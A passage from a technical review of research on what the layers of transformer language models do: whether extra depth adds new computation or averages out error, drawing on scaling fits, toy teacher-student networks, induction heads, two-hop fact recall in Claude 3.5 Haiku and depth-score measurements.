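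Swapping neighbouring layers also leaves longer chains of dependence nearly intact. If layer 30 uses a result from layer 20, that result is still available when layers 20 and 21 are swapped. The same applies to running layers in parallel pairs. With layers 4 to 29 paired, Llama 2 7B still runs 13 steps in sequence over that stretch, enough for a fairly long chain of composition. Shuffling or parallelising a long stretch is a stricter test because it also disrupts distant dependencies. Llama 2 7B still worked when this was done to about ten middle layers, but its perplexity rose noticeably.

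## Does adding layers bring new computation or average out error?

Deeper models generally perform better. Csordás and colleagues took 132 base models (models without instruction training) from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public table of benchmark scores, and fitted a linear regression that predicts a model's score from its number of layers, residual stream width and MLP width. Depth strongly predicted the score even with both widths held constant ($p < 0.0001$), and it still did when they grouped the models by family. If many late layers only refine a prediction, it isn't obvious why adding more layers should help.

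The regression doesn't show that depth is a better use of parameters than width. Doubling the number of layers at constant width roughly doubles the parameters in those layers, so the deeper model is also larger. Csordás and colleagues left out the total number of parameters because it correlates so closely with the other variables. The regression also has no term for the amount of training text, although grouping models by family probably removes some of its effect.

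Extra layers might add steps that a shallower model has no room for, or they might do the same work more accurately. Liu and colleagues made the most direct attempt to find out which by measuring how the residual stream moves in models of different depths, how the loss (the average penalty $-\ln p$) falls as layers are added, and how small networks behave when trained to learn a known function.

### How far each layer turns the stream

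Liu and colleagues measured the angle by which each layer turns a token's residual stream, ignoring changes in length, which normalisation removes. They ran web documents through Pythia-410M, which has 24 layers, and recorded about two million tokens. The first and last layers turn the stream by nearly 90 degrees. For most tokens, each layer in between turns it by about 26 degrees.

Composition predicts early stopping for simple inputs. To look for it, the researchers treated each token's 24 angles as a single point and plotted the points along the two directions in which they differed most. The points formed two clusters. The middle layers turned the tokens in one cluster, 99.6% of the total, by similar amounts and hardly moved the other 0.4%.

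The tokens that stop early do not seem to be easy. Liu and colleagues found that the ones they checked were the first tokens of documents, which often behave oddly for other reasons. Gahtan and colleagues report that in Llama 3.1 8B, the first token's residual stream grows to about 310 times the normal length at layer 2. A contribution of ordinary size barely changes the direction of a stream that long. If something similar happens in Pythia, the small cluster is weak evidence of how much processing a token needs.

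Liu and colleagues then compared Pythia models of different depths. The first and last layers turn the stream by similar amounts across these models, but the average turn in the middle layers shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/L$, where $L$ is the number of layers. The stream's growth alone would not produce this. If every layer added a perpendicular vector of the same length, the stream's length after $l$ layers would be proportional to $\sqrt{l}$, and the average turn would shrink only as $1/\sqrt{L}$. Doubling the number of layers would then reduce the average turn by about 29%, instead of the 50% implied by $1/L$.

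Qwen 2.5 models and Meta's OPT models gave broadly similar results, but in OPT the last layer does not rotate the residual stream by a large angle, and the two clusters are very close together. Liu and colleagues suggest that several of OPT's final layers together perform a fixed function that the last layer performs alone in the other families.

They conclude that composition does not describe most layers for most tokens. Their evidence is strong against one version of composition, in which a 36-layer model repeats the 24 layers of a shallower model and adds 12 more levels of abstraction, but weaker against others. A chain of 22 different steps, each writing one new feature of similar relative size, would also turn the residual stream evenly for every token. A prediction can also stop changing before the stream does. Words such as "the" reach the top rank near layer 5 in the tuned-lens results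 of Gupta and colleagues, but later layers still change the stream at those positions.

### Do neighbouring layers do the same thing?

Liu and colleagues found that neighbouring layers' contributions are only weakly correlated, with a large angle between them. If the layers followed a smooth path, their contributions would be nearly parallel. The weak correlation is consistent with averaging, but also with composition, because layers that each write a different new feature would make unrelated contributions too.

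Averaging makes a more specific prediction. If each layer contributes $(u + \varepsilon_l)/L$, every pair of layers has the shared part $u$ in common, however far apart they are. With independent errors of typical length $\lVert\varepsilon\rVert$, the cosine similarity between any two contributions is about

$$\frac{\lVert u\rVert^2}{\lVert u\rVert^2 + \lVert\varepsilon\rVert^2}$$

If the errors are three times as long as $u$, the cosine similarity is 0.1, or an angle of 84 degrees. Averaging is therefore consistent with weak correlation between neighbouring layers, but the same correlation should appear between layers 10 and 40. Comparing distant layers would be a better test than comparing neighbours.

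Gahtan and colleagues found that layers' contributions are correlated, which seems to contradict the result from Pythia. They calculated how similar a model's states would be if its layers' contributions had their measured sizes but were otherwise unrelated. In all sixteen of their models, the real states were more similar than calculated. Including the measured similarity between contributions made the calculated states more similar than the real ones, so correlation between contributions is more than enough to account for the extra similarity.

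The two results are compatible because they come from different measures. Gahtan and colleagues used centred kernel alignment, which compares how two layers' vectors vary across many passages and ignores any rotation between them. Suppose two layers both record whether a passage is about sport, but write it in perpendicular directions. Centred kernel alignment rates their contributions as the same, although the angle between them is 90 degrees. The layers carry redundant information, but their errors would not cancel in the simple sum that averaging assumes, because the errors lie in different directions.

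### How error should fall with depth

Liu and colleagues worked out how quickly the loss should fall under averaging and along a smooth path. In averaging, each layer's error is of order $1/L$, because each supplies only that fraction of the update. Independent errors partly cancel, so $L$ of them add up to only about $\sqrt{L}$ times one error:

$$\text{state error} \sim \sqrt{L}\cdot\frac{1}{L} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{L}}$$

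The loss is lowest when the final state is exactly right, and for small errors it rises with the square of the error. The part of the loss caused by limited depth is therefore proportional to $1/L$.

On a smooth path, each layer's error comes from taking a straight step along a curve. The curve's direction changes by about $1/L$ over a step of length $1/L$, so the error is about $1/L^2$. If the $L$ errors are independent, they combine to $\sqrt{L}/L^2 = L^{-3/2}$, and squaring this gives a loss proportional to $L^{-3}$. If they all point the same way, as when straight steps around a circle drift steadily outwards, they add up to $1/L$ and the loss is proportional to $L^{-2}$.

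Both smooth-path results assume that the network has finished training. Before then, the main source of error is that each layer has not yet learned the right direction. That error is of order $1/L$ per layer, just as in averaging, and it can give the same $1/L$ loss.

| Account | State error | Loss from limited depth | That loss at 80 layers, as a share of its value at 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging, independent errors | $L^{-1/2}$ | $L^{-1}$ | 1/2 |
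| Smooth path, fully trained, independent errors | $L^{-3/2}$ | $L^{-3}$ | 1/8 |
| Smooth path, fully trained, errors in one direction | $L^{-1}$ | $L^{-2}$ | 1/4 |
| Smooth path, partly trained, independent errors | $L^{-1/2}$ | $L^{-1}$ | 1/2 |

Suppose a 40-layer model has a loss of 2.00, of which 0.08 comes from limited depth. If extra layers average out error, a model of the same width would have a loss of 1.96 with 80 layers and 1.94 with 160. On a fully trained smooth path with independent errors, 80 layers would already reach 1.93, leaving at most 0.01 to gain. Averaging can therefore explain why depth keeps helping, with shrinking gains, even if the extra layers compute nothing new.

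Composition has no general exponent for how loss falls with depth, because the gain depends on how many steps the text requires. But it can also make the loss from limited depth inversely proportional to the number of layers. Suppose that $1/k$ of predictions need more than $k$ sequential steps and that each layer can do one step. A 40-layer model would then fail on 2.5% of predictions and an 80-layer model on 1.25%. If each failure adds the same amount to the loss, doubling the depth halves the loss from limited depth without any averaging. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rigorously exclude other mechanisms that produce the same exponent and similar internal states.

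### The fit to real models

To measure the exponent, Liu and colleagues used results from Chinchilla, a 2022 study in which DeepMind trained many language models of different sizes on different amounts of text. They assumed that width $w$, depth $L$ and the number of training tokens $D$ each add a separate term to the loss:

$$\text{loss} = \frac{c_w}{w^{\alpha_w}} + \frac{c_L}{L^{\alpha_L}} + \frac{c_D}{D^{\alpha_D}} + \text{loss}_0$$

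The constant $\text{loss}_0$ is the loss that no model can remove, because the next word is never fully predictable. The researchers based this formula on earlier results rather than deriving it from first principles. They fitted it to 203 points after leaving out the 40 with the highest loss, most of which came from early in training.

The fitted exponents were $1.2 \pm 0.3$ for depth, $0.98 \pm 0.08$ for width and $0.30 \pm 0.01$ for data. The formula matched the losses to within 0.4% on average and did equally well on held-out points.

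The depth exponent is much less certain than the other two. The 0.3 is a standard error, so a 95% interval runs from about 0.6 to 1.8. Across that range, going from 40 to 80 layers leaves between 66% and 29% of the depth term. The interval includes 1, narrowly excludes 2 and clearly excludes 3. Since the first and last layers behave differently from the rest, Liu and colleagues also fitted the formula with $L - 2$ in place of $L$, and got an exponent of $1.1 \pm 0.2$. They count the move towards 1 as support for averaging in the middle layers, but the change is well within the uncertainty of either fit.

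They also refitted the formula 200 times on random resamples of the 203 points. The depth exponent averaged 1.01 across these fits, with a standard deviation of 0.02. That is 15 times smaller than the standard error of 0.3, although both should estimate the same uncertainty. The difference may arise because many combinations of values fit almost equally well and the fitting procedure stops at a similar one each time. The larger estimate is safer to use until someone explains the difference.

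Such ambiguity would not be surprising, because the wider Chinchilla models also tend to be deeper. Liu and colleagues found that depth in these models grows roughly as $w^{0.67}$. If the relation were exact, a depth term with exponent $\alpha_L$ would behave like a width term with exponent $0.67\alpha_L$. At $\alpha_L = 1.46$, which is inside the interval, the depth and width terms would have the same exponent in width, and no amount of data could separate them. At $\alpha_L = 1.2$, the exponents would be 0.80 and 0.98, which are still close.

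The depth estimate therefore relies on models with unusual ratios of depth to width. Accuracy on held-out points doesn't validate this estimate, since most of those models have the usual ratios too. Training models at several depths for each width, on the same text, would measure the depth term more directly.

If the exponents for width and depth are both 1, the loss for a given number of parameters $N$ should be lowest when width and depth grow in proportion. Since $N$ is roughly proportional to $w^2L$, both then grow as $N^{1/3}$, and both terms of the loss shrink as $N^{-1/3}$. The Chinchilla study had reported an exponent of 0.34 for model size, and Liu and colleagues suggest that inverse depth scaling may help explain it. The agreement is a useful consistency check but not independent evidence, because the 0.34 and the new exponents come from the same set of models. Those models don't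 follow the predicted proportions, although the three largest GPT-3 models roughly do.

### Small networks with a known target

Real models are too complex to show which mechanism produces a given exponent. Liu and colleagues therefore trained small "student" networks to imitate a deeper "teacher". The teacher had 128 layers with fixed random weights, and the students had 6 to 48 layers. The students were as wide as the teacher, so width could not limit them. All the networks were residual networks made only of MLPs, and the inputs were random vectors rather than text.

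In one set of experiments, all the teacher's layers had the same weights. The teacher's state moved along a smooth path because each layer applied the same rule to a slightly changed state. In the other set, each layer had its own random weights, so the state moved more like a random walk, with no smooth path for a student to follow.

The researchers also varied how sharply peaked the teacher's output probabilities were by dividing its scores by a temperature before applying softmax. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 give the top option a probability of 66.5% at a temperature of 1 and 99.995% at 0.1.

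| Teacher's layers | Student | Fitted depth exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Different weights | Standard | About 1 at every temperature |
| Same weights | Standard, fully trained | About 3 |
| Same weights | Standard, early in training or with sharply peaked targets | About 1 |
| Different weights | Two MLPs per block, to follow curves better | About 1 |
| Same weights | Two MLPs per block, to follow curves better | About 4 |

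Giving students two MLPs per block tests whether they follow a smooth path. The first MLP takes the state half a step forward, and the second uses that midpoint to choose the direction of the whole step. This reduces the error from approximating a curve with straight steps, so it should help only if the path is smooth. It helped with the smooth teacher, although the exponent fell short of the predicted 5, possibly because the larger students hadn't finished training. It didn't change the exponent with the other teacher.

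Students of the teacher with different weights also resembled language models internally. Their layers rotated the hidden state by similar amounts, the average rotation shrank as $1/L$, and the contributions of neighbouring layers were nearly perpendicular. Liu and colleagues conclude that ensemble averaging probably causes the inverse scaling in language models too.

The toy experiments support that conclusion but leave two gaps. The first is that they don't settle how a student imitates the teacher with different weights, which is a chain of 128 layers, each reading what the earlier ones wrote. The student might average, or it might learn a shorter chain that approximates the long one. The exponent and the angles suggest averaging, but removing or shuffling the student's layers would test more directly whether they are interchangeable.

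The other gap is that a partly trained smooth path also gives an exponent of 1. Sharply peaked targets slowed training too much for the students to finish, and language contains many of these targets, such as "City" after "New York". Liu and colleagues answer that their formula has a separate term for training data, so the depth term should describe what remains once training is complete. This argument holds only if the effects of depth and training add up. In the toy model they interact, since the depth exponent changes during training, and the formula has no term for an interaction.

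The loss curve therefore cannot rule out a smooth path that language models have only partly learned. The weak correlation between neighbouring layers is evidence against a smooth path, but it is not decisive, because neighbouring layers' contributions were far from parallel even in students of the smooth teacher, though closer to parallel than in the other students. Sun and colleagues provide stronger evidence against a smooth path, since repeating the centre layer of Llama 2 7B damaged the model.

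### Matching the layers of two models

Csordás and colleagues approached the question by comparing a shallow language model with a deeper one. They used Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which has 28 layers, and Qwen 2.5 14B, which has 48. For every pair of layers, they trained a linear map $f$ to predict the large model's residual stream from the small model's, and measured the relative error:

$$\frac{\lVert h^{\text{large}}_l - f(h^{\text{small}}_m)\rVert}{\lVert h^{\text{large}}_l\rVert}$$

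One model has 28 layers and the other has 48, so this required about 1,340 maps and took 80 GPU-days.

If the large model used its extra layers for new computation, some of its states should be hard to predict from any layer of the small one. In that case, Csordás and colleagues expected about 28 layers to be predictable. Instead, layers at the same *relative* depth matched best, so layer 14 of the small model, for example, would correspond to about layer 24 of the large one. The researchers conclude that the large model is more likely a stretched version of the small one than a model that does something entirely new.

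The diagonal pattern is good evidence against the idea that a deep model is a shallow model with extra levels on top. But shared inputs and outputs could produce much of it. Both models start from the same tokens and end by predicting the same next word, so their early states mainly reflect the current token and their late states mainly reflect the prediction. The two models will therefore match in their early layers and in their late layers, whatever their middle layers compute.

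A simple calculation shows how the rest of the diagonal could follow. Suppose that in both models the signal from the current token fades steadily from 1 to 0 through the stack, while the signal for the next word grows from 0 to 1, and that the small model's states also contain a little noise. The small model's state 28% of the way up then gives the best linear prediction of the large model's state 20% of the way up. For the large model's states at 50% and 80%, the best predictions come from the small model's states at 50% and 72%. These matches lie close to a diagonal, although the calculation doesn't require the two models to take the same intermediate steps.

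A stronger test would predict each middle state of the large model from the small model's first and last states together. If the small model's matching middle layer predicted that state clearly better than those two did, the two models would have to share something beyond their inputs and outputs.

The diagonal also shows only which layer of the small model predicts best, not whether the prediction is complete. Any new computation in the large model would be in the part the maps fail to predict. If a new feature made up 2% of the stream's length, missing it would barely change the relative error, even if the answer depended on it. Csordás and colleagues note that their result comes from one pair of models and needs to be checked on others, including deeper ones. They chose this pair because both models fitted on one processor and differed more in depth than the suitable Qwen 3 models did.

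### Does the refining part grow with the model?

If deeper models are stretched versions of shallower ones, the change from building to refining should come at the same relative depth in both. Hu and colleagues tested this on Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. The table gives the layer where the average cosine similarity between contributions and the residual stream turns positive, with the effective depth ratio in brackets. It covers the instruction-trained versions because the two smaller base models they tested had extra mathematics training, which makes them harder to compare with the larger ones.

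| Model | Layers | HellaSwag | Layers above | GSM8K | Layers above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 28 | 16 (0.61) | 11 | 20 (0.75) | 7 |
| 7B | 28 | 17 (0.64) | 10 | 20 (0.75) | 7 |
| 14B | 48 | 27 (0.58) | 20 | 32 (0.69) | 15 |
| 32B | 64 | 43 (0.69) | 20 | 46 (0.73) | 17 |

Hu and colleagues describe the ratio as remarkably stable and conclude that larger models contain a growing number of layers that don't build features. The step from 28 to 48 layers fits that description, since the number of layers above the sign change roughly doubles. The step from 48 to 64 layers doesn't fit, because all 16 extra layers fall below the sign change on HellaSwag and 14 of them do on GSM8K.

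The four model sizes also cover only three depths, because the 1.5B and 7B models both have 28 layers. Within a single model, the sign change moves by three to five layers between the two tests, which is too much variation to distinguish a constant ratio from one that changes slowly. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the two logit-lens measures rise slightly with model size.

Even a perfectly constant ratio would not show that added layers average out error. A model that averages would keep the same proportions as it gets deeper, but so would one that stretches a fixed chain of steps over more layers, as in *A theory of platonic representations in language models*.

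### Groups of layers

Liu and colleagues conclude that layers may form *functional groups*, in which several layers share one job and different groups do different jobs. This is a weaker conclusion than "most layers average", since composition would take place between groups and averaging within them. Adding layers would make each group larger without adding new ones, and the loss would fall mainly because each group does its job more accurately.

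This would produce the same scaling. Suppose a model has $K$ groups of $L/K$ layers, and the layers in a group estimate the same update with independent errors of variance $\sigma^2$. Averaging within a group reduces the variance to $K\sigma^2/L$. If the errors of the groups then simply add up, the total is

$$K \cdot \frac{K\sigma^2}{L} = \frac{K^2\sigma^2}{L}$$

For any fixed number of groups, this is still proportional to $1/L$, so the exponent cannot show whether a model does one job or ten in sequence.

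Functional groups would also explain the diagonal between the two Qwen models and a roughly constant effective depth ratio. Liu and colleagues found direct evidence of such groups by tracing one fact through Pythia-12B. Two groups of layers had different roles, and these groups seem to span similar fractions of the depth in other models. One example is limited evidence, but the four stages Lad and colleagues describe also suggest that layers at different depths do different jobs.

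On this account, adding layers brings new computation only if $K$, the number of groups, grows with depth. The available scaling data cannot show whether it does, because a small increase in $K$ would change the exponent by less than its uncertainty. Shuffling experiments on models of different depths might, since shuffling layers within a group should do little harm and shuffling them across a group boundary should do much more. If a deeper model only has larger groups, the stretches of layers that can be shuffled with little harm should get longer in proportion to its depth. If it has more groups, there should be more of these stretches, each about the same length as in the shallower model.

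## What shows that later layers build on earlier ones?

Proofs show that stacked layers can use one intermediate result to work out another in a single pass, and experiments show that trained models sometimes do. This would be impossible if every layer only refined a prediction or averaged out error. It is much less clear how often trained models do this, and how far up the network.

### What extra layers make possible

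In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) study how many layers a transformer needs as its input gets longer. A transformer with a fixed number of layers can only solve problems in the class TC⁰, which are roughly those that a circuit with a fixed number of stages can solve by doing many simple operations in parallel at each stage. Deciding whether a path connects two points in a network is probably not in this class, although this relies on unproven conjectures. Extra width is a poor substitute for depth, because a fixed-depth model stays within TC⁰ even if its width grows polynomially with input length.

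A small increase in depth makes a large difference. Suppose a prompt lists eight links, A→B, B→C and so on up to H→I, and asks where the chain that starts at A ends. Following one link per round takes eight rounds. But attention works at all positions at once, so it can extend every letter's pointer in the same round. Each letter starts with a pointer to the next letter, except I, which points to itself. In each round, attention replaces every letter's pointer with the pointer of the letter it points to.

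| | A points to | C points to | E points to | G points to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | B | D | F | H |
| After round 1 | C | E | G | I |
| After round 2 | E | G | I | I |
| After round 3 | I | I | I | I |

The reach doubles each round, so three rounds cover eight links and ten rounds cover 1,024. Each round uses what the previous one wrote, so this is composition, even though it takes fewer rounds than the chain has links. Doubling also requires a lot of unnecessary work, such as finding where the chain leads from C.

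Merrill and Sabharwal use the same idea for networks with branches. Their construction records, for every pair of points, whether a path of at most one link connects them, then at most two, then four. In each new round, a pair counts as connected if the previous round connected both points to some midpoint. For $n$ points this takes $18 + 2\lceil \log_2 n \rceil$ layers, so 32 layers are enough for 128 points and 80 layers for about 2.1 billion. The construction also needs $n^3$ filler tokens as working space, which would limit a deep model long before its number of layers did. It needs about 2.1 million tokens for 128 points and about $10^{28}$ for 2.1 billion.

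Such theorems show that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. Merrill and Sabharwal therefore trained models to track the arrangement of five objects through a long series of shuffles. They measured the longest series that models with 6 to 24 layers could follow with at least 95% accuracy. Doubling the length took about 4.8 more layers, close to the four in their theoretical construction. Doubling the width of a six-layer model let it follow only about seven more shuffles. These results come from favourable conditions, because the models trained on 100 million sequences of this one task, with the correct arrangement given after every shuffle, and only the best run at each size was reported.

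### Induction heads

The simplest well-understood case of one layer building on another is the induction head, which continues a pattern that occurred earlier in the text. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) gives the example sequence "baebcabebdea". The last letter is *a*, and the previous *a* came before a *b*, so the prediction is *b*.

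This takes two steps. In the first layer, each position attends to the position before it and records which letter is there, so the *b* after the earlier *a* now has a record that an *a* came before it. In the second layer, the final *a* attends to the position with that record and copies the *b*. The second layer depends on the first because the stream at *b* initially contains nothing about the preceding letter.

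*One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (2024), by Sanford and colleagues, proves that one layer is not enough for this task unless the layer is very large. The product of its width, number of heads and numerical precision would have to grow at least in proportion to the length of the text.

Sanford and colleagues extended the task by repeating the look-up. In the example, the first hop leads to a *b*. The previous *b* came before a *c*, so the answer after two hops is *c*. They prove that $\lfloor \log_2 k \rfloor + 2$ layers are enough for $k$ hops. One hop takes the two layers of an ordinary induction head, and each additional layer can double the number of hops, so five layers are enough for eight.

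Small models trained on this task matched the formula. Four layers could handle up to four hops, five layers up to eight, and six layers up to sixteen. Their attention patterns also corresponded closely to the intermediate pointers in the proof. Training can therefore produce the doubling method, at least in a small model trained on little else.

This makes effective depth harder to interpret, because a short chain of dependent layers can carry out many reasoning steps. But the method works here because the prompt contains every link, so the model can start extending all of them at once. When the facts are stored in the weights instead, the model may have to retrieve them in order. For example, "the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*" doesn't mention John Lennon, so unless the model has memorised the combined fact, it has to identify him before it can look up his wife.

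### Two facts in one pass

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) found in *Hopping Too Late* that language models answering questions of this kind identify the bridge entity, here Lennon, in their early layers. Later layers then work out the answer, Yoko Ono. Composition predicts this order because the second look-up needs the result of the first.

It may also explain why a model can store both facts and still fail to combine them. Layers have different weights, so a fact that an early layer can retrieve may not be available in a later one. If the model identifies Lennon too late, the remaining layers may not contain the knowledge needed to find his wife. Biran and colleagues say this could happen in some cases. Chain-of-thought prompting would avoid the problem, because the second look-up could restart from the first layer.

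A correct answer doesn't show that the model took both steps. "Imagine" and "Yoko Ono" often appear in the same texts, so a model could learn to connect them without using Lennon. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024) addresses this problem. One way to check is to change the intermediate result inside the model and see whether the answer changes.

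Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. Theirs is one of the few studies on this question that look beyond open-weight models. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model correctly answers Austin.

To trace how it does so, they replaced the model's MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder of 30 million features and kept the attention patterns from the original run. They then drew an *attribution graph*, a diagram of how features influence each other and the output. After they grouped related features by hand, the graph showed "Dallas" features activating "Texas" features, which combined with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin". The graph also contained a shortcut from Dallas to Austin that didn't pass through Texas.

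A graph of a substitute model is only indirect evidence of how the real model works, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it by suppressing features in Claude itself. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected those for naming a capital, and Claude named other state capitals instead of Austin. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, Claude answered with something other than a capital.

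In the most informative test, the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features, which they had identified by asking the same question about Oakland instead of Dallas. The model then answered Sacramento. The prompt still said "Dallas", so a model that relied only on a direct association between Dallas and Austin would still have answered Austin. The result is good evidence that the model computes the capital from its internal representation of the state.

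The experiment doesn't show how much the two-step route contributes when nobody intervenes. The researchers set the suppressed features to negative multiples of their normal values, which may have given this route more influence than usual. They also needed stronger interventions to make the model answer for some places that are not US states, possibly because those features fit less naturally into the mechanism.

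Cross-layer transcoders can represent a chain of several steps as separate one-step links. That bias would tend to hide composition, so the Texas step is somewhat more convincing. But Lindsey and colleagues warn that a graph may also show indirect effects that don't exist in the real model. They consider changes in the model's actual output the most important check.

Lindsey and colleagues' work on poetry shows an intermediate result affecting later tokens. Claude had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and it ended the second line with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line. Changing them there altered the probability of the final word, while changing them at other positions had no effect. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in about half the poems they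 examined. Csordás and colleagues looked for this kind of reuse by later tokens in their future-token test and found little of it in the late layers of Llama 3.1 70B. The two results conflict only if the planned words first appear in Claude's late layers.

### Training a model to deduce in one pass

*The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, by Vompa and Tammet (2026), tests whether more layers let a model make longer deductions without writing out the steps. Each puzzle lists facts and rules, such as "A is true" and "if A and B, then C", and asks whether a particular statement follows. The training puzzles require up to six rounds of applying the rules. Half the answers are yes, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

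Some of the models were trained with an additional *corrective objective*, learning both to answer each puzzle directly and to write out the deduction step by step. A mask kept the model from using either answer to produce the other, so the direct answer still came from a single pass, but both tasks trained the same weights.

The table shows the accuracy of direct answers. The new puzzles come from a different generator that arranges the statements in levels, which makes it harder to succeed by exploiting statistical quirks of the training puzzles.

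| Layers | New puzzles, without the objective | New puzzles, with it | Training type, without the objective | Training type, with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 65.6% | 85.7% | 83.3% | 98.4% |
| 16 | 53.9% | 96.6% | 52.3% | 99.9% |
| 32 | 61.6% | 99.6% | 82.7% | 100.0% |

Adding layers improved accuracy only with the corrective objective, and Vompa and Tammet conclude that models need the objective to learn this kind of reasoning. But the 16-layer model trained without it did barely better than guessing even on the type of puzzle it trained on, so its training seems to have failed altogether. The table also gives a single figure for each depth, although results without the objective can vary widely between runs. Four-layer models trained without it scored 71% on three-step puzzles of the training type, with a spread of about 15 points across three random starts. With it, they scored 90%,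 with a spread of 0.2 points. The results are good evidence that ordinary training on direct answers is unreliable here, but weak evidence that depth can never help without the objective.

The benefit of depth is clearer with the training objective. Depth also helped more than width. The 32-layer model reached 99.6% on the new puzzles, while an eight-layer model widened to roughly the same size reached 89.5%.

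The trained models still needed many more layers than the theory requires. A six-step puzzle would need about six layers if each layer applied one round of rules. But on new puzzles with up to 30 statements, only models with at least 48 layers gave direct answers whose accuracy was within one percentage point of that of written-out deductions at every number of steps. Vompa and Tammet do not have a full explanation, but they suggest that deeper models spread each deduction over several layers, partly to cancel interference between features. If so, the layers would work much like the functional groups that Liu and colleagues propose.

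Vompa and Tammet also found signs of the doubling method in an eight-layer model, by reading its provisional answer after every layer. When each rule had only one condition, the number of layers needed for the answer to become clear was usually about $\log_2$ of the number of steps, or about three layers for six steps. With three conditions per rule, it took about as many layers as steps. Doubling takes more work in that case, because merging a three-condition rule with the rules that establish each condition can produce a rule with nine conditions. These readings are only correlational, and the researchers think a model may mix the two methods.

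The 32-layer model correctly answered 72.0% of new, longer puzzles in one pass and 92.3% when it wrote out its reasoning. These puzzles took seven to twelve steps, more than any in training. The models were also very different from ordinary language models. The eight-layer version had about 2.2 million parameters and no MLPs, every input token carried a label for its logical role, and tokens within the puzzle could attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones.

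Vompa and Tammet also tested open language models with around 30 billion parameters. When the models answered the levelled puzzles directly, their accuracy fell to chance once a deduction took two or more steps, while Qwen 3 30B stayed above 90% when it could write out its reasoning. Pretraining evidently doesn't guarantee that a model can carry out such deductions in one pass, even if it has dozens of layers and can do each step in writing.

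### Room for both composition and refinement

This evidence is compatible with refinement in the late layers, because a model could do a great deal of composition in the first half or two-thirds of its layers and use the rest to adjust the prediction. An induction head needs two layers, and the question about Dallas needs a few dependent steps. The first half of Llama 3.1 70B has 40 layers, which by Merrill and Sabharwal's formula is enough to find paths among 2,048 points, given sufficient working space.

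Two-hop questions challenge a strict division into halves more strongly, because Biran and colleagues place the second hop in later layers. If those layers lie above the midpoint, part of the upper half is still composing. As earlier sections explained, a final step like this can look like refinement in skipping experiments, so those experiments are mainly evidence against longer chains of composition within the upper half.

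The traced circuits can't show how common composition is. Lindsey and colleagues call their examples existence proofs and a biased sample. Their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even for those it captured only a small part of the computation. Its failure on the other prompts isn't evidence against composition, because a graph can be unreadable for many reasons. To estimate how often models compose, researchers would have to choose prompts at random and record the highest layer that uses an earlier layer's result. They could also vary the number of hops in a question and measure which layers the model needs, which gives a less direct estimate but works on many more prompts.

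## Do harder problems use more layers?

If a model solves problems by composing intermediate results across layers, problems with more steps should use more layers, and later steps within a problem should run in later layers. To work out (7 + 5) × 3 − 6 in a single pass, for example, the model would have to compute 12 in one layer, 36 in a later layer, and 30 in a layer after that. A model that runs the same fixed computation on every input would show neither pattern.

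The expected increase in layers depends on the problem. When a chain in the prompt doubles in length, the doubling method needs only one more round. If the facts are in the model's weights, each extra hop may need at least one more layer and probably several. Finding no increase is therefore stronger evidence against composition when the questions are about stored facts.

### Depth scores stay flat

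Csordás and colleagues tested the prediction with a *depth score*, the average layer index weighted by each layer's effect $e_l$ on later tokens:

$$d = \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{L} l\,e_l}{\sum_{l=1}^{L} e_l}$$

To get $e_l$, they ran their future-token test at several points in the answer and averaged layer $l$'s largest effects over the later layers. The table shows three invented cases for a four-layer model.

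| Problem | $e_1$ | $e_2$ | $e_3$ | $e_4$ | Depth score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 2.0 |
| Hard, with the work moving up | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 2.7 |
| Hard, with more work at both ends | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 2.0 |

In the last row, layer 4 matters twice as much as it does for the easy problem, but layer 1 matters more too, so the score stays the same. The depth score works like an average layer position, weighted by how much each layer matters. It rises when later layers matter more relative to earlier ones, but it can miss a problem that makes more use of both early and late layers.

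Csordás and colleagues drew 20 random examples for each difficulty level of MATH, a collection of competition problems, and for each number of hops in MQuAKE, whose questions chain several facts. The score stayed flat as difficulty or the number of hops increased, in both the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 models.

The MATH levels rate whole problems, and a harder problem may need a longer solution whose individual steps are no harder. MQuAKE is a better test because the number of hops is known and the facts are in the weights. But the score still counts only effects on later tokens, so if a late layer carries out the last hop where the answer begins, that hop is counted only if later answer tokens use it. A random sample may also include questions the model can't answer, and there is no reason to expect four steps of computation on a four-hop question it gets wrong.

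### When does the model stop needing a number?

Csordás and colleagues also looked at the steps within single problems. In *residual erasure*, they replaced one token's residual stream after one layer with an uninformative average from GSM8K problems and measured how much the answer's probabilities changed. If erasing a number after layer 20 makes no difference, the model has already used whatever information the answer requires from that token. If a model works through a sum from left to right, erasing the last number should affect the answer up to a higher layer than erasing the first.

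*Integrated gradients* estimates each token's importance without erasing anything. An ordinary gradient gives the effect of a tiny change, which can be zero even for an input that matters, if its effect has levelled off. Integrated gradients instead averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline $x'$ to the actual value $x$:

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

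For example, let $F(x) = \min(x, 1)$, with a baseline of 0 and an actual value of 2. The gradient at 2 is zero, but the average gradient from 0 to 2 is 0.5, so the formula gives 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is how much the input raised the output.

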